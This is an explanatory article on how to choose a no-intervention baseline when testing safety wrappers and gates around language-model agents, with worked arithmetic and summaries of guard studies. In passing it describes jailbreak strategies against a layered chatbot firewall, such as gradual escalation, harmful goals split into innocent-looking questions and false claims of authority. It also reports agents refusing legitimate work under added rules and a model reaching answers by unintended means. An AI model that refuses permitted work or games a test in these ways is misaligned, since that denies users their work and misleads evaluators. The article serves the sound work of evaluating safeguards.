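# Choosing a no-intervention baseline when testing whether a safety wrapper or gate improves a language model's decisions

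## What is compared when a safety wrapper is tested?

A safety wrapper is software around a language model that adds instructions, checks, revision or blocking without changing the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training. Many wrappers contain a gate, which allows each proposed action or answer, blocks it, sends it back for revision or passes it to a person. Wrappers matter most for agents, which are language models with tools. An agent edits files, queries databases and sends messages, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads its output.

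Testing whether a wrapper improves an agent's decisions requires comparing at least two conditions, or arms. One arm is the wrapped model. Another is the raw model, which is the same model with its ordinary prompt, tools and permissions but without the layer under test. The raw model's results on the same cases, scored the same way, are the no-intervention baseline. Even well-known work on guards has left out the raw model, and researchers can compute several popular measures of a guard's success without running it.

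### One report, with and without a layer

Suppose an agent in a hospital has drafted a report on waiting times and is about to publish it. A table in the appendix still contains patients' names and record numbers.

With no layer, the agent may post the file as it stands, or it may open the appendix, find the names and remove them. Agents without a guard take the safe route fairly often. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 desktop tasks, each with a tempting unsafe shortcut planted in it. With no guard, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely.

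An advisory layer only adds text to what the agent reads. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gives coding agents 15 conditional rules distilled from 461 recorded failures, and the agent loads those that fit the current instruction. The rules don't change permissions or intercept actions. In the hospital, a layer of this kind would remind the agent to check a file for personal data before release. The agent might follow the reminder, ignore it, or abandon the report. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that a monitoring model predicts failure, but the agent receives them after the action has gone ahead, which would be too late for a publication.

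A gate with a veto stops the publishing call before it runs, and what happens next depends on the design. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's system, the gate returns a short reason and the agent proposes another action from the same state. The agent gets at most two retries, after which the episode ends and counts as unsuccessful. The hospital agent may therefore remove the names and publish on its second attempt, or it may run out of attempts even though the report could have been published safely. A gate that only refuses can prevent the leak but cannot get the report published. In a driving task, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) found that Llama Guard, a safety classifier that only refuses, left the agent's success rate no higher than that of the unguarded model.

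### Why the gate's log is not enough

Let Y₁ be the outcome of a case with the layer and Y₀ the outcome of the same case without it. Each outcome is 1 if the complete report goes out free of identifiers and 0 otherwise. The effect of the layer on the case is Y₁ − Y₀, which is +1 if the layer turned a failure into a success, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.

A deployed gate produces evidence about Y₁ only. Counting every block in its log as a harm averted assumes that Y₀ would have been 0 every time, when some of the blocked actions might have been harmless. In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of office workflows that end in the same action, but one complies with policy and the other breaks it because of something that happened earlier, such as a missing approval. The hospital's publishing call also looks the same whether or not somebody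 cleaned the appendix an hour before. When Cong and colleagues audited a marketing agent in commercial use, they replayed each flagged action in a sandbox and counted it only if fixed rules confirmed that a violation would follow.

Without the gate, the model might also have corrected itself. Suppose the gate blocks an earlier step, in which the agent copies the draft into an outgoing folder. The raw agent might have checked the folder before publishing and removed the names. Replaying the blocked step shows what that step does, but not what the agent would have done next.

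A threat that gets past a guard does not always end in harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in physical environments, therefore reports the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard never intervenes separately from the share in which the harmful result occurs, which is typically lower. The "Safety Rate" in *DreamGuard* (2026) measures only intervention. It is the share of unsafe trajectories (recorded sequences of an agent's steps) in which the guard intervenes at least once before the end. For guards that return a plain yes or no, a flag counts as an intervention, so a guard could score 100% without changing any outcome.

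The remedy is to run the raw model as a separate arm. This is easier in software than in medicine, because an experimenter can restore the files and run the same case again without the wrapper. Dai and Wang began every run from a fresh container with the same repository, model, tools and permissions, so that their rules were the only difference between arms. A language model may still act differently on two runs of the same case, so they ran each task three times in each arm.

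### One hundred cases

A paired comparison, which runs both arms on the same cases, yields a two-by-two table. These figures are invented, for 100 reports like the hospital's:

| | Right with the gate | Wrong with the gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the gate | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong without the gate | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The recovery rate is the share of the raw model's failures that the wrapper turns into successes, here 12 of 30, or 40%. The damage rate is the share of the raw model's successes that the wrapper turns into failures, here 7 of 70, or 10%. The net change is 12 − 7, a gain of five successes in 100 cases. The other 81 cases don't affect it because their outcome is the same with and without the wrapper.

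Vasudev and colleagues put the same accounting into a formula (they call damage "disruption"). With p for the raw model's failure rate, r for the recovery rate and d for the damage rate,

net change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

For the table, this gives 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.05. The wrapper has no net effect when the model's failure rate p equals d/(r + d), which is 20% here. If the same gate, with the same two rates, is used with a better model that fails in only 10 of 100 cases, it recovers four cases and damages nine.

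Suppose the gate's log records blocks in 31 of the 100 cases. Twelve of those blocks improved the report's score, seven lowered it, and twelve left it unchanged. The log doesn't show which blocks had which effect, and a dashboard might present all 31 as leaks prevented.

Published experiments rarely print this table in full, but several give enough to fill it in.

| Comparison | Raw failure rate | Recovery rate | Damage rate | Net change (points) |
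|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan: 45 desktop tasks, safe completion | 38% | 6% | 4% | 0 |
| Dai and Wang: 100 coding tasks, no abnormal behaviour | 74% | 55% | 12% | +38 |
| Vasudev and colleagues: 50-task pilot on household tasks | 89% | 12% | 56% | +4.7 |

The household pilot has a high damage rate but still shows a net gain, because the raw agent (a small model, Qwen-3-8B) had so few successes to lose. In the desktop tasks, the guard turned one of 17 unsafe runs into a safe one and halted one of 28 safe runs. It also halted a second unsafe run. If "right" means safe and finished, that run counts as wrong both with and without the guard. But a halted run is plainly better than a leak, so Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan report unsafe completions separately. The unsafe completion rate fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of two runs out of 45.

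Dai and Wang's row shows how much the result depends on what counts as wrong. Abnormal behaviour, such as editing files outside the task, appeared only without the rules in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, in both arms in 33 and in neither in 23. An agent that dropped the hospital report could pass on this measure. Their stricter score also requires the agent to handle a planted trap correctly and finish all legitimate work. The gain on that score was smaller, from 21.7% to 35.0% of runs. Refusal of legitimate work rose from none to 19.3%, though the layer could not block anything. Every task contained a trap, so the raw agent's high failure rate does not indicate how often it would fail in ordinary use.

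### Accuracy on labels and effect on decisions

Another common way to test a guard is to measure how well it sorts labelled examples. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, had each guard model sort 7,232 prompts into safe and unsafe. Its headline figure is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe prompts caught). It also reports how many safe prompts each guard lets through and how long the guard takes. These results are useful for choosing between classifiers, but no protected model answered the prompts, so the scores don't measure how many of the unsafe prompts that model would have refused without a guard.

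*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn written safety rules into program code, which then checked what another agent proposed to do. The study tested this guard on a hospital database agent, where access depends on the user's role, and on a web agent bound by six rules, such as no car hire without a driving licence. Using GPT-4, the guard labelled 98.7% of the database cases and 90.0% of the web cases correctly. The study compared it with a model prompted to act as a guard, with Llama Guard, and with safety rules written into the agent's own prompt, but did not test the agent with neither a guard nor added rules.

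The omission may matter little for violations, since the unmodified database agent did not have the access rules and could hardly have obeyed them. It matters more for the claim that GuardAgent does not impair useful work. Xiang and colleagues kept only tasks that the agents already performed correctly, so a guard could lower performance on them but never raise it. They report that 100% of permitted requests still ended in the right answer in every setting. That cannot be right by their own definition, which counts a wrongly denied request as a failure. With Llama 3.1 on the web tasks, their precision and recall figures imply about 14 wrongful denials among 100 permitted requests, so the score could be at most about 86%.

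Cong and colleagues later compared GuardAgent with an unguarded arm. On their benchmark, GuardAgent cut the share of workflows that ended in a violation from 0.87 to 0.03, while task success fell from 1.00 to 0.94. This is evidence of an effect, but they made the risky workflows by editing scripted ones, so the unguarded figure reflects planted violations more than the choices of a live model. Other work still compares guards by label accuracy. *SafePred* (2026), for example, reports 78.9% accuracy on labelled steps for GuardAgent and 90.6% for its own method.

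Accuracy has been a poor proxy for effect where researchers have measured both. Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic (a model that predicts failure) with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it would rank a random failing example as riskier than a random succeeding one 94% of the time. They let it undo the agent's last action whenever it predicted failure. On a set of research questions, one model's success rate stayed at 70.3% and another's fell from 64% to 38%. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded if left alone. A critic with few false alarms can still lower the success rate if the model copes badly with each one.

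Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's guard fell short for another reason: actions in the trapped tasks were harder to classify than those in the labelled test set. The guard classified 79.9% of 324 labelled actions correctly but left safe completion unchanged. On actions from the trapped tasks, no guard they tried exceeded an F1 of 0.48, averaged over the three labels. A sound evaluation tests classification and task outcomes separately. *MobileGrail* (2026) does this for phone agents by testing the classifier on labelled steps and then running 110 tasks with and without the guard.

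### Control groups in medicine

Medicine settled much of this vocabulary long ago. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (ICH, 2000) is a guideline agreed between drug regulators and industry in Europe, Japan and the United States. It remains in force, and the European Medicines Agency lists it as the current version on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*. According to the guideline, a control group shows how the same patients would have fared without the new treatment, or with another treatment that already has proven benefits. The guideline distinguishes five kinds of control group.

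| Control | What the comparison patients receive | Counterpart for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | No study treatment | The raw model |
| Placebo | An identical-looking treatment without the drug | A sham gate, which acts like the real one but whose verdicts carry no information about risk |
| Active treatment | A different treatment | An active control: a cheaper or simpler remedy, such as one added sentence in the prompt |
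| Different doses | Other fixed amounts of the same drug | The same gate at several thresholds, or with more or less say over each action |
| External or historical | Whatever patients outside the trial received | Logs from before the gate, or published scores |

The raw model is thus a no-treatment control, a design with the known weakness that everyone can see which arm received the treatment. ICH recommend this design mainly where the endpoints are objective, and advise using a blinded evaluator where possible. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's checks of files and permissions are objective. Dai and Wang's human reviewers could tell the arms apart, because the rules appeared in the traces they were judging.

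More studies should compare doses of a wrapper, meaning different levels of intervention. *RAIL Guard* (2026) comes close to this with four arms of 1,600 runs each: no guardrail, checks on text only, checks on tool calls before they run, and those checks plus revision of the plan. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gave a guard's predictions increasing control over the agent and found that safety did not rise steadily and that the benefits varied by model and environment.

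GuardAgent's comparison with other guards corresponds to an active control in medicine. Beating an active treatment counts as evidence that a new drug works because the older treatment is assumed not to make patients worse. That assumption may not hold for guards. On the database cases, Llama Guard's labels were right 50.3% of the time, which is about chance, and putting the rules in the prompt cut correct answers to permitted requests to 3.2% with GPT-4. A new guard can therefore beat both of these baselines and still produce worse results than using no guard.

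ICH trusts historical controls least, but they are the controls a company with a new gate will already have. A company uses a historical control when it compares incident counts from the months before and after it installed the gate. If the supplier updated the underlying model during that period, the company cannot use the counts to separate the update's effect from the gate's.

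## What should the no-intervention arm leave in place?

The raw model keeps its ordinary prompt, tools and permissions, but it is not obvious what counts as ordinary. Before a hospital deploys a commercial model, the developer has trained it to refuse some requests, and may also have added safety instructions to the prompt and placed classifiers in front of the model to intercept certain requests. Anyone testing an additional gate must decide which of these protections to keep in the baseline.

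### Three models called "raw"

Some developers keep a helpful-only version of a model, which lacks the training that teaches refusal. It is useful for finding out what the model could do if its safety training failed. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign, the helpful-only version was well short of being able to run one by itself, and the fully trained model refused. Using a helpful-only version as the baseline would make almost any gate look better than it is, because the gate would get credit for refusals that the fully trained model makes without it.

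Researchers more often use the safety-trained model through the developer's programming interface (API), without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. This baseline may be less safe than the product customers use. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with the bare API, and it also reports an improvement from such instructions for a later model, Mythos 5.1. A gate tested against the bare API could therefore improve on it partly by repeating instructions already in the product's prompt.

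The shipped product may also include filters. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that prompts the classifiers flagged never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, only a separate log entry showed the switch. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal.

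So "Raw Fable 5" may be a mixture of two models, and a wrapper could change the proportions. If the wrapper adds instructions that mention dangerous biology, the provider's classifiers might flag more prompts, and part of the difference between the arms would come from a change of model. An evaluator working in one of these apps should use the logs to report how many cases each model answered in each arm.

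| Baseline | Protections left on | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | No refusal training or filters | What could the model do if its safety training failed? |
| Safety-trained model through a bare API | Training only | What do the product's prompt and filters contribute? |
| Product as shipped | Training, provider's prompt and filters | Should a customer add another layer? |

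The hospital's no-intervention arm should be the product it would use, with the hospital's own instructions and file permissions in place. An assessor who wants to know what the provider's biology filter contributes should switch off only that filter.

### What has to match between the arms

Both arms need the same model release, and they should run over the same days because a model's filters can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that it continues to refine the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 so that they block fewer legitimate requests. Alternating between the arms case by case spreads any such change over both.

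The no-intervention arm should keep the same system prompt, except for text that belongs to the wrapper, the same tools, and any permission checks that the software would impose anyway. For example, the "No Prediction" arm of *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* keeps native permissions on. If the hospital's file system already requires confirmation before a file leaves the network, the baseline should include that confirmation.

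Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, can reverse a comparison. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares two models that classify content under a written policy with the general models from which OpenAI made them. The larger pair scored as follows on MMMLU, a test of knowledge in 14 languages:

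| Reasoning effort | Original model | Safeguard model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.1% | 78.1% | +4.0 |
| Medium | 79.3% | 79.9% | +0.6 |
| High | 81.3% | 80.9% | −0.4 |

Comparing the safeguard model at high effort with the original at low effort would show a gain of 6.8 points, even though the safeguard model does slightly worse when both run at high effort. These two models have different weights, but the same mistake is possible when testing one model with and without a wrapper.

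Both arms need the same retry rule. Repeating a crashed run is reasonable, but repeating wrong answers in only one arm gives that arm extra chances. If a wrapper uses extra attempts by design, the baseline needs a matched budget (the same number of calls, tokens or attempts). Refusals by the provider's filter are easy to miscount. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the API reports these refusals with the status code for a successful request and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A test script that checks only for error codes would count them as ordinary answers.

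The no-intervention arm must use the same scoring method as the intervention arm, and that method must be accurate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a language model as judge and then checked what a keyword rule for spotting refusals would have found. The rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The raw model must also be able to meet the criterion for success, which was a problem in a recent study of a control-room assistant.

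### A control room without its governance layer

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for the operators of an electricity transmission grid. The model answers operators' questions by calling tools that look up measurements or run simulations on a software copy of the Greek network. Every call passes through a governance layer that enforces four rules. Only nine listed tools can run, each request gets at most five steps, and tools with side effects wait for the operator's approval. The model also may not write numbers itself, so it inserts an identifier such as F1, and the layer fills in the value from the tool's result.

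The study compared the full system with two baselines. B1 keeps the model and the tools but removes the governance layer. B2 keeps the layer and the tools but replaces the model with fixed rules that match each request to a tool. Each arm ran 118 tasks three times. The full system and B1 used Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small open model.

| Result | Full system | B1: no governance | B2: no model |
|---|---|---|---|
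| Runs with an unapproved side effect | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers with every number traceable to the tools | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Routine tasks completed | 172 of 186 (92.5%) | 88 of 186 (47.3%) | 144 of 186 (77.4%) |
| Approval, fault and attack tasks completed | 161 of 168 | 15 of 168 | 147 of 168 |
| All tasks completed | 94.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% |

Governance appears to triple the success rate. Mylonas and colleagues say that only the intended factor differs between the arms, but B1 differs from the full system in several ways. The full system gives the model short summaries of each result, while B1 gives it the raw output, up to 12,000 characters at a time. B1's prompt also differs, telling the model to answer directly instead of using identifiers. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that B1's loss of traceable numbers is the effect of all the differences combined.

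Another of their experiments helps separate these changes. In 132 runs of numerical tasks, they switched off the summaries and the final check on numbers but kept the identifiers and the other controls. Unsupported numbers reached the operator in 9 runs, and 80.3% of tasks were completed, compared with 90.2% with both stages on. In B1, unsupported numbers appeared in 94 of the 186 routine runs, which included 54 runs on notifications and network layout that the smaller experiment left out. Even if all 54 had unsupported numbers, at least 40 of the other 132 B1 runs did too, compared with 9 in the smaller experiment.

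Raw tool output therefore explains only a small part of B1's failure. The rest comes from the identifiers, the changed prompt or the execution controls, though the execution controls seem the least likely to affect whether a number is correct. Mylonas and colleagues developed the governed prompt with the same model. A fair B1 would need a prompt developed with equal care and might do considerably better.

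The scoring also works against B1. In 126 runs, the request is malformed, lacks data, meets a failed service or needs approval, and success requires a structured diagnostic or approval response that only the layer produces. B1 failed all 126, which account for half of its 251 failures. Some of these failures were fair, since B1 made up values in all 30 runs where data was missing. But it would also have failed if it had told the operator in plain words that a requested table did not exist.

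The 45 unapproved side effects came from tools that only simulate a line outage or start a forecast. In 36 of the 45 runs, the operator had made an ordinary request for the action. The test script, playing the operator, also approved the full system's proposals, so the same kind of job was going to run with or without the gate. The result confirms that actions run without approval once the approval step is removed, which would be true of any model. It does not measure how often this model would do something the operator did not want.

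The study is strong evidence that the layer enforces its rules. The rules held in all 1,416 runs across four models, and the layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. The study is weaker evidence that the layer improves on an ordinary assistant. For that comparison, the raw arm should have the same summaries, a well-developed prompt, any confirmation step that the control room already uses, and scoring that accepts a clear refusal in any wording.

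B2 keeps the governance but replaces the language model with rules, so it measures what the model adds. It completed 15 percentage points fewer routine tasks than the full system. Of its 42 failures, 36 were on multi-step tasks, which it could not attempt, and six were on wind power requests that it mistook for solar. All twelve multi-step tasks use the same sequence of two tools, so one more rule might have raised B2 to 180 of 186, above the full system's 172. These tasks therefore give little reason to use a language model, though real operators would presumably phrase their requests in more varied ways.

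### The raw agent's own scaffold

A language model only produces text. To use tools, it needs a program, called a scaffold, that passes its requests to them, returns the results and determines when the run ends. Even a raw agent has a scaffold, so the baseline score depends partly on which one the experimenter picked.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the choice of scaffold changes a model's score. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Five models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model made three attempts at each question under each of three scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles that plan, act and review.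 In Planner-then-Executor, the model writes a full plan and then carries it out. On the 86 harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

That 28-point difference excludes many Claude runs that crashed because of a software fault in handling fetched web pages, mostly under the two scaffolds that plan ahead. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the difference to 14 points. Starace treats the larger figure as the corrected one, but excluding the crashed runs may also remove questions that depended on the web, mainly from two of the three arms. The tools also differed, since the ReAct arm had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor.

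The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of scaffold structure. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86.0% with Planner-then-Executor. This is good evidence that structure alone can change the score by about 11 points for at least one model.

An experimenter also can't measure the swing between scaffolds on one model and assume it for another. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from planning than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 to 6 points. Planner-then-Executor was the best scaffold for Gemini on the harder questions, but on the easier ones it left Claude Haiku 4.5 at 22.6%, 23 points below Haiku's best score.

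Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found the same unevenness in results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. After adjusting for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. That ranking is tentative because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's. Gundlach and colleagues also note that their results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they chose as a baseline. If they had chosen a scaffold without tools, many of the others would have looked far better.

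Safety scores can also depend on the scaffold. Gringras gave six models four safety benchmarks, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average score by 0.8 points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts and then combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because the splitting step dropped the answer options from most of the parts. But on a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Each scaffold came with its own prompts, so these results show the combined effect of scaffold and prompts, as with B1.

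The safest way to test a gate is to add it to the scaffold already in use and change nothing else. Suppose the hospital uses a ReAct agent, and a vendor offers it a gate built into a new planning scaffold. If the hospital compares only these two systems, it will attribute any effect of the planning to the gate. It can separate the two effects by adding an arm that uses the new scaffold with the gate switched off.

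### Removing one gate or the whole stack

Many papers on layered defences include an ablation, which switches off one part at a time, but this gives little information about what the model would do with no defences. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) reports both an ablation and a comparison with no defences, for a chatbot protected by four gates, each able to block on its own. The intent gate assesses what a request would accomplish, the context gate discounts claims of authority, the consistency gate checks for escalation over a conversation, and the output gate checks the model's answer before releasing it.

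The table gives the percentage of attacks that obtained at least one harmful answer. The attack types are direct requests, gradual escalation, harmful goals split into innocent-looking questions, and conversations written by human attackers.

| Gates in use | Direct | Escalating | Split | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 10 | 30 | 74 |
| All four | 1 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| All but intent | 1 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
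| All but context | 1 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| All but consistency | 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| All but output | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 |

For direct requests, the four gates together cut the success rate by 44 points, but removing any one of them raises it by at most one point. The intent gate fired first in 89 of the 92 blocks on these requests, and without it, the other gates caught most of the same attacks. A reader who saw only the single-gate rows might conclude that no gate matters. For the human-written attacks, the increases from removing each gate separately add up to 20 points, a third of the 60-point effect of all four gates together.

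A gate may also look useless because no test case needs it. In Guida and colleagues' tests, none of the standard attacks relied on a false claim of authority, so removing the context gate changed almost nothing. They then wrote 16 attacks that did. The full firewall blocked 12 of them, but it blocked none without the context gate.

The study ran every conversation once with blocking disabled, recorded all four verdicts, and then worked out what each smaller set of gates would have stopped, instead of rerunning the chatbot for each set. This is efficient for a gate that simply refuses, but it would not work for an agent that can try another route after a block.

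In the control room, removing only the step limit overstated the looping that the limit was meant to prevent. On multi-step and adversarial tasks, 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps with only the step limit off, compared with 8 of 78 with the whole governance layer off. The rest of the layer may cause some of the looping, for instance if the model keeps retrying calls that the layer has rejected. The first result is relevant to an operator who already runs this layer and is considering dropping the step limit, while the second is relevant to a control room that has no such layer.

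### Baselines copied from an earlier source

Taking the raw model's score from an earlier paper saves the cost of running it, but makes the baseline a historical control. In the invented hospital figures, the model got 70 of 100 reports right without the gate and 75 with it. If last year's release got only 60 right, using its published score as the baseline would make the gate appear to add 15 correct reports, when ten of them are due to the newer model.

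Published scores for the same model may come from very different conditions. Starace cites results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, of 33% with little effort to get the best out of the model and 62.2% with more. If a wrapper brought the model to 50%, its developers could report a gain of 17 points or a loss of about 12, depending on which published figure they used as the baseline.

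Published scores also change. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one of the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57% because an improved check found more cases where the model had reached the answer by unintended means. The correction is tiny, but a paper that copied the original score would still report it, even if the correction had been larger.

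Re-running the raw model alongside the wrapped one avoids all of this. If a full run is too expensive, the experimenter can run the current raw model on a random sample of the old cases under the new scoring and compare its score on them with the old score. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the copied baseline is unusable. Some models cannot be run again, so anyone who tests a wrapper on such a model should run the raw arm while the model is still available. Starace, for example, could not pin the version of Google's preview model and lists this as a risk to reproducing the results.

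## When does a strong raw model already match the wrapped one?

A wrapper can raise a model's success rate only by correcting cases the raw model gets wrong, so the most it can gain, called the headroom, is the raw model's failure rate. If the raw model fails on 30 of 100 hospital reports, even a perfect gate can add at most 30 points, and that limit drops to 3 points if the next release fails on only 3. Real gates also turn some correct decisions into wrong ones, so a raw model can match its wrapped version well before its own failures reach zero.

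### The arithmetic of headroom

Vasudev and colleagues' formula for the net change in success rate combines the raw failure rate p, the recovery rate r and the damage rate d. Collecting its terms in p gives

net change = (r + d) × (p − p*), with p* = d/(r + d).

p* is the break-even failure rate. Each one-point improvement in the raw model reduces the wrapper's gain by r + d points, which is half a point for the hospital's hypothetical gate.

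This formula gives a recovered failure and a damaged success the same weight. If leaking patients' names is k times as bad for the hospital as holding back a harmless report, the break-even rate falls to d/(kr + d). With k = 10, the hospital's gate breaks even at 2.4% instead of 20%. A raw model can therefore match the wrapped one on success rate while the wrapper is still worth having.

Small headroom also makes a gain hard to detect. In a paired comparison, at least six cases must change, all in the wrapper's favour, for an exact test to reach significance at the usual 5% level. With headroom of 3%, even a perfect gate would need about 200 cases to produce six such changes on average. A 50-case trial that shows no difference is therefore weak evidence that a strong model doesn't need the gate.

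### A guard with a low break-even rate

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on 580 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated tools for work such as email, scheduling and customer service. To succeed, the agent must make the same tool calls as a reference solution and give an accurate final answer. In 182 scenarios, the tools return problematic output, such as an error, incomplete data or an attacker's instruction. Most failures are mistakes in using tools. Nearly half of those by Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models tested, came from leaving out a call that the task needed.

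The study's guard runs three checks before each tool call. They look for invalid arguments, for a needed tool that the agent has skipped, and for redundant calls. If a check fails, the agent gets written feedback and up to two retries, after which the guard blocks the call and alerts a person. Naik and colleagues report enough for Opus 4.5 to fill in the full table:

| | Right with the guard | Wrong with the guard | Total |
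|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the guard | 427 | 2 | 429 |
| Wrong without the guard | 30 | 121 | 151 |
| Total | 457 | 123 | 580 |

The guard corrected 30 of the 151 scenarios Opus failed, a recovery rate of 19.9%, and spoiled 2 of the 429 it got right, a damage rate of 0.5%. The net gain is 28 cases, or 4.8 points. At the same recovery and damage rates, the guard would break even on a model that failed about 2.3% of the scenarios. Opus failed 26%, so the guard had many failures to correct.

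Two lost successes are too few to estimate the damage rate precisely. Its 95% interval is about 0.06% to 1.7%, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 8% if the recovery rate stays at 19.9%. The guard produces a net gain for Opus across that whole range. For a later model that failed on only 5% of the scenarios, the measured rates would give a gain of about half a percentage point, but the interval is wide enough that the true effect could be a small loss.

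Even that projection assumes that both rates carry over to another model, and the study's own results suggest that they don't. It compared the guard with a cheaper remedy, safety instructions added to the system prompt. These are the four models for which it states both gains, with raw failure rates from LlamaIndex, the agent framework that contains the guard:

| Model | Raw failure rate | Gain from safety instructions (points) | Gain from the guard (points) |
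|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.3% | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.7% | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 29.2% | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.8% | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The guard's gain for the other two models was also between 2.8 and 7.7 points. The safety instructions barely helped the three strongest models.

GPT-5.2 Pro failed more often than Opus without the guard, but gained about half as much from it. If the guard damaged 0.5% of GPT-5.2 Pro's successes, as it did for Opus, it must have recovered only about 11% of the failures, and the break-even failure rate would be about 4%. If it instead recovered 19.9% of the failures, as it did for Opus, it must have damaged about 4% of the successes, and the break-even failure rate would be about 18%. A new model's failure rate is therefore not enough to predict how an existing guard will affect its results.

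The gain of 5.7 points for Opus also differs from the 4.8 points in the counts. This may be partly because the study's main results are averages that give each of six areas of work equal weight, although the areas differ in size. The counts are easier to check, so 4.8 is the safer figure.

Several features of the design may have made the guard look better than it would in an office. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran all three checks, wrote the scenarios and judged the results. A guard that runs on the model behind the reference solutions may agree with them more often than an independent guard would. The raw arm had no second model and no retries, so the gain includes whatever extra attempts alone would have achieved. Naik and colleagues chose the three checks after seeing which failures were common, so the checks may recover fewer failures on tasks that nobody studied in advance.

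### Plain coding agents against specialised harnesses

The same test applies to wrappers meant to make a model more capable. Several research groups have built harnesses for penetration testing, which means looking for weaknesses in a computer system with the owner's permission. These harnesses add specialised roles, memory and planning to a language model. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) measured how much of the harnesses' success an ordinary coding agent achieves with the same model. They used the XBOW benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Each application hides a piece of text, and a run succeeds if the agent finds it, so no judge is needed to score the runs.

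To choose a plain agent as the baseline, Dhakal and colleagues ran three general-purpose coding agents twice each, all with GPT-5 and a limit of $0.75 per task. OpenAI's Codex solved 70 tasks in each run, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. They chose Codex because it was the strongest. A harness called MAPTA solved 80 tasks with GPT-5, which was 9.6 points ahead of Codex, 23.6 ahead of OpenCode and 26.9 ahead of Pi. They count a gap above 15 points as a substantial advantage for the harness, so using either weaker agent as the baseline would have changed the verdict.

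They also tried adding security instructions to Codex. One version solved 64 and 58 tasks, another solved 60 and 68, and both cost more than Codex with its default prompt. The default prompt was therefore the stronger baseline, although it contains nothing specific to security.

The main comparison pairs each harness's published score with the score of Codex running the closest available model. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt.

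| Harness and model | Harness, published score | Plain Codex, average pass@1 | Gap (points) | Plain Codex, solved in at least one of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 | 88.5% |

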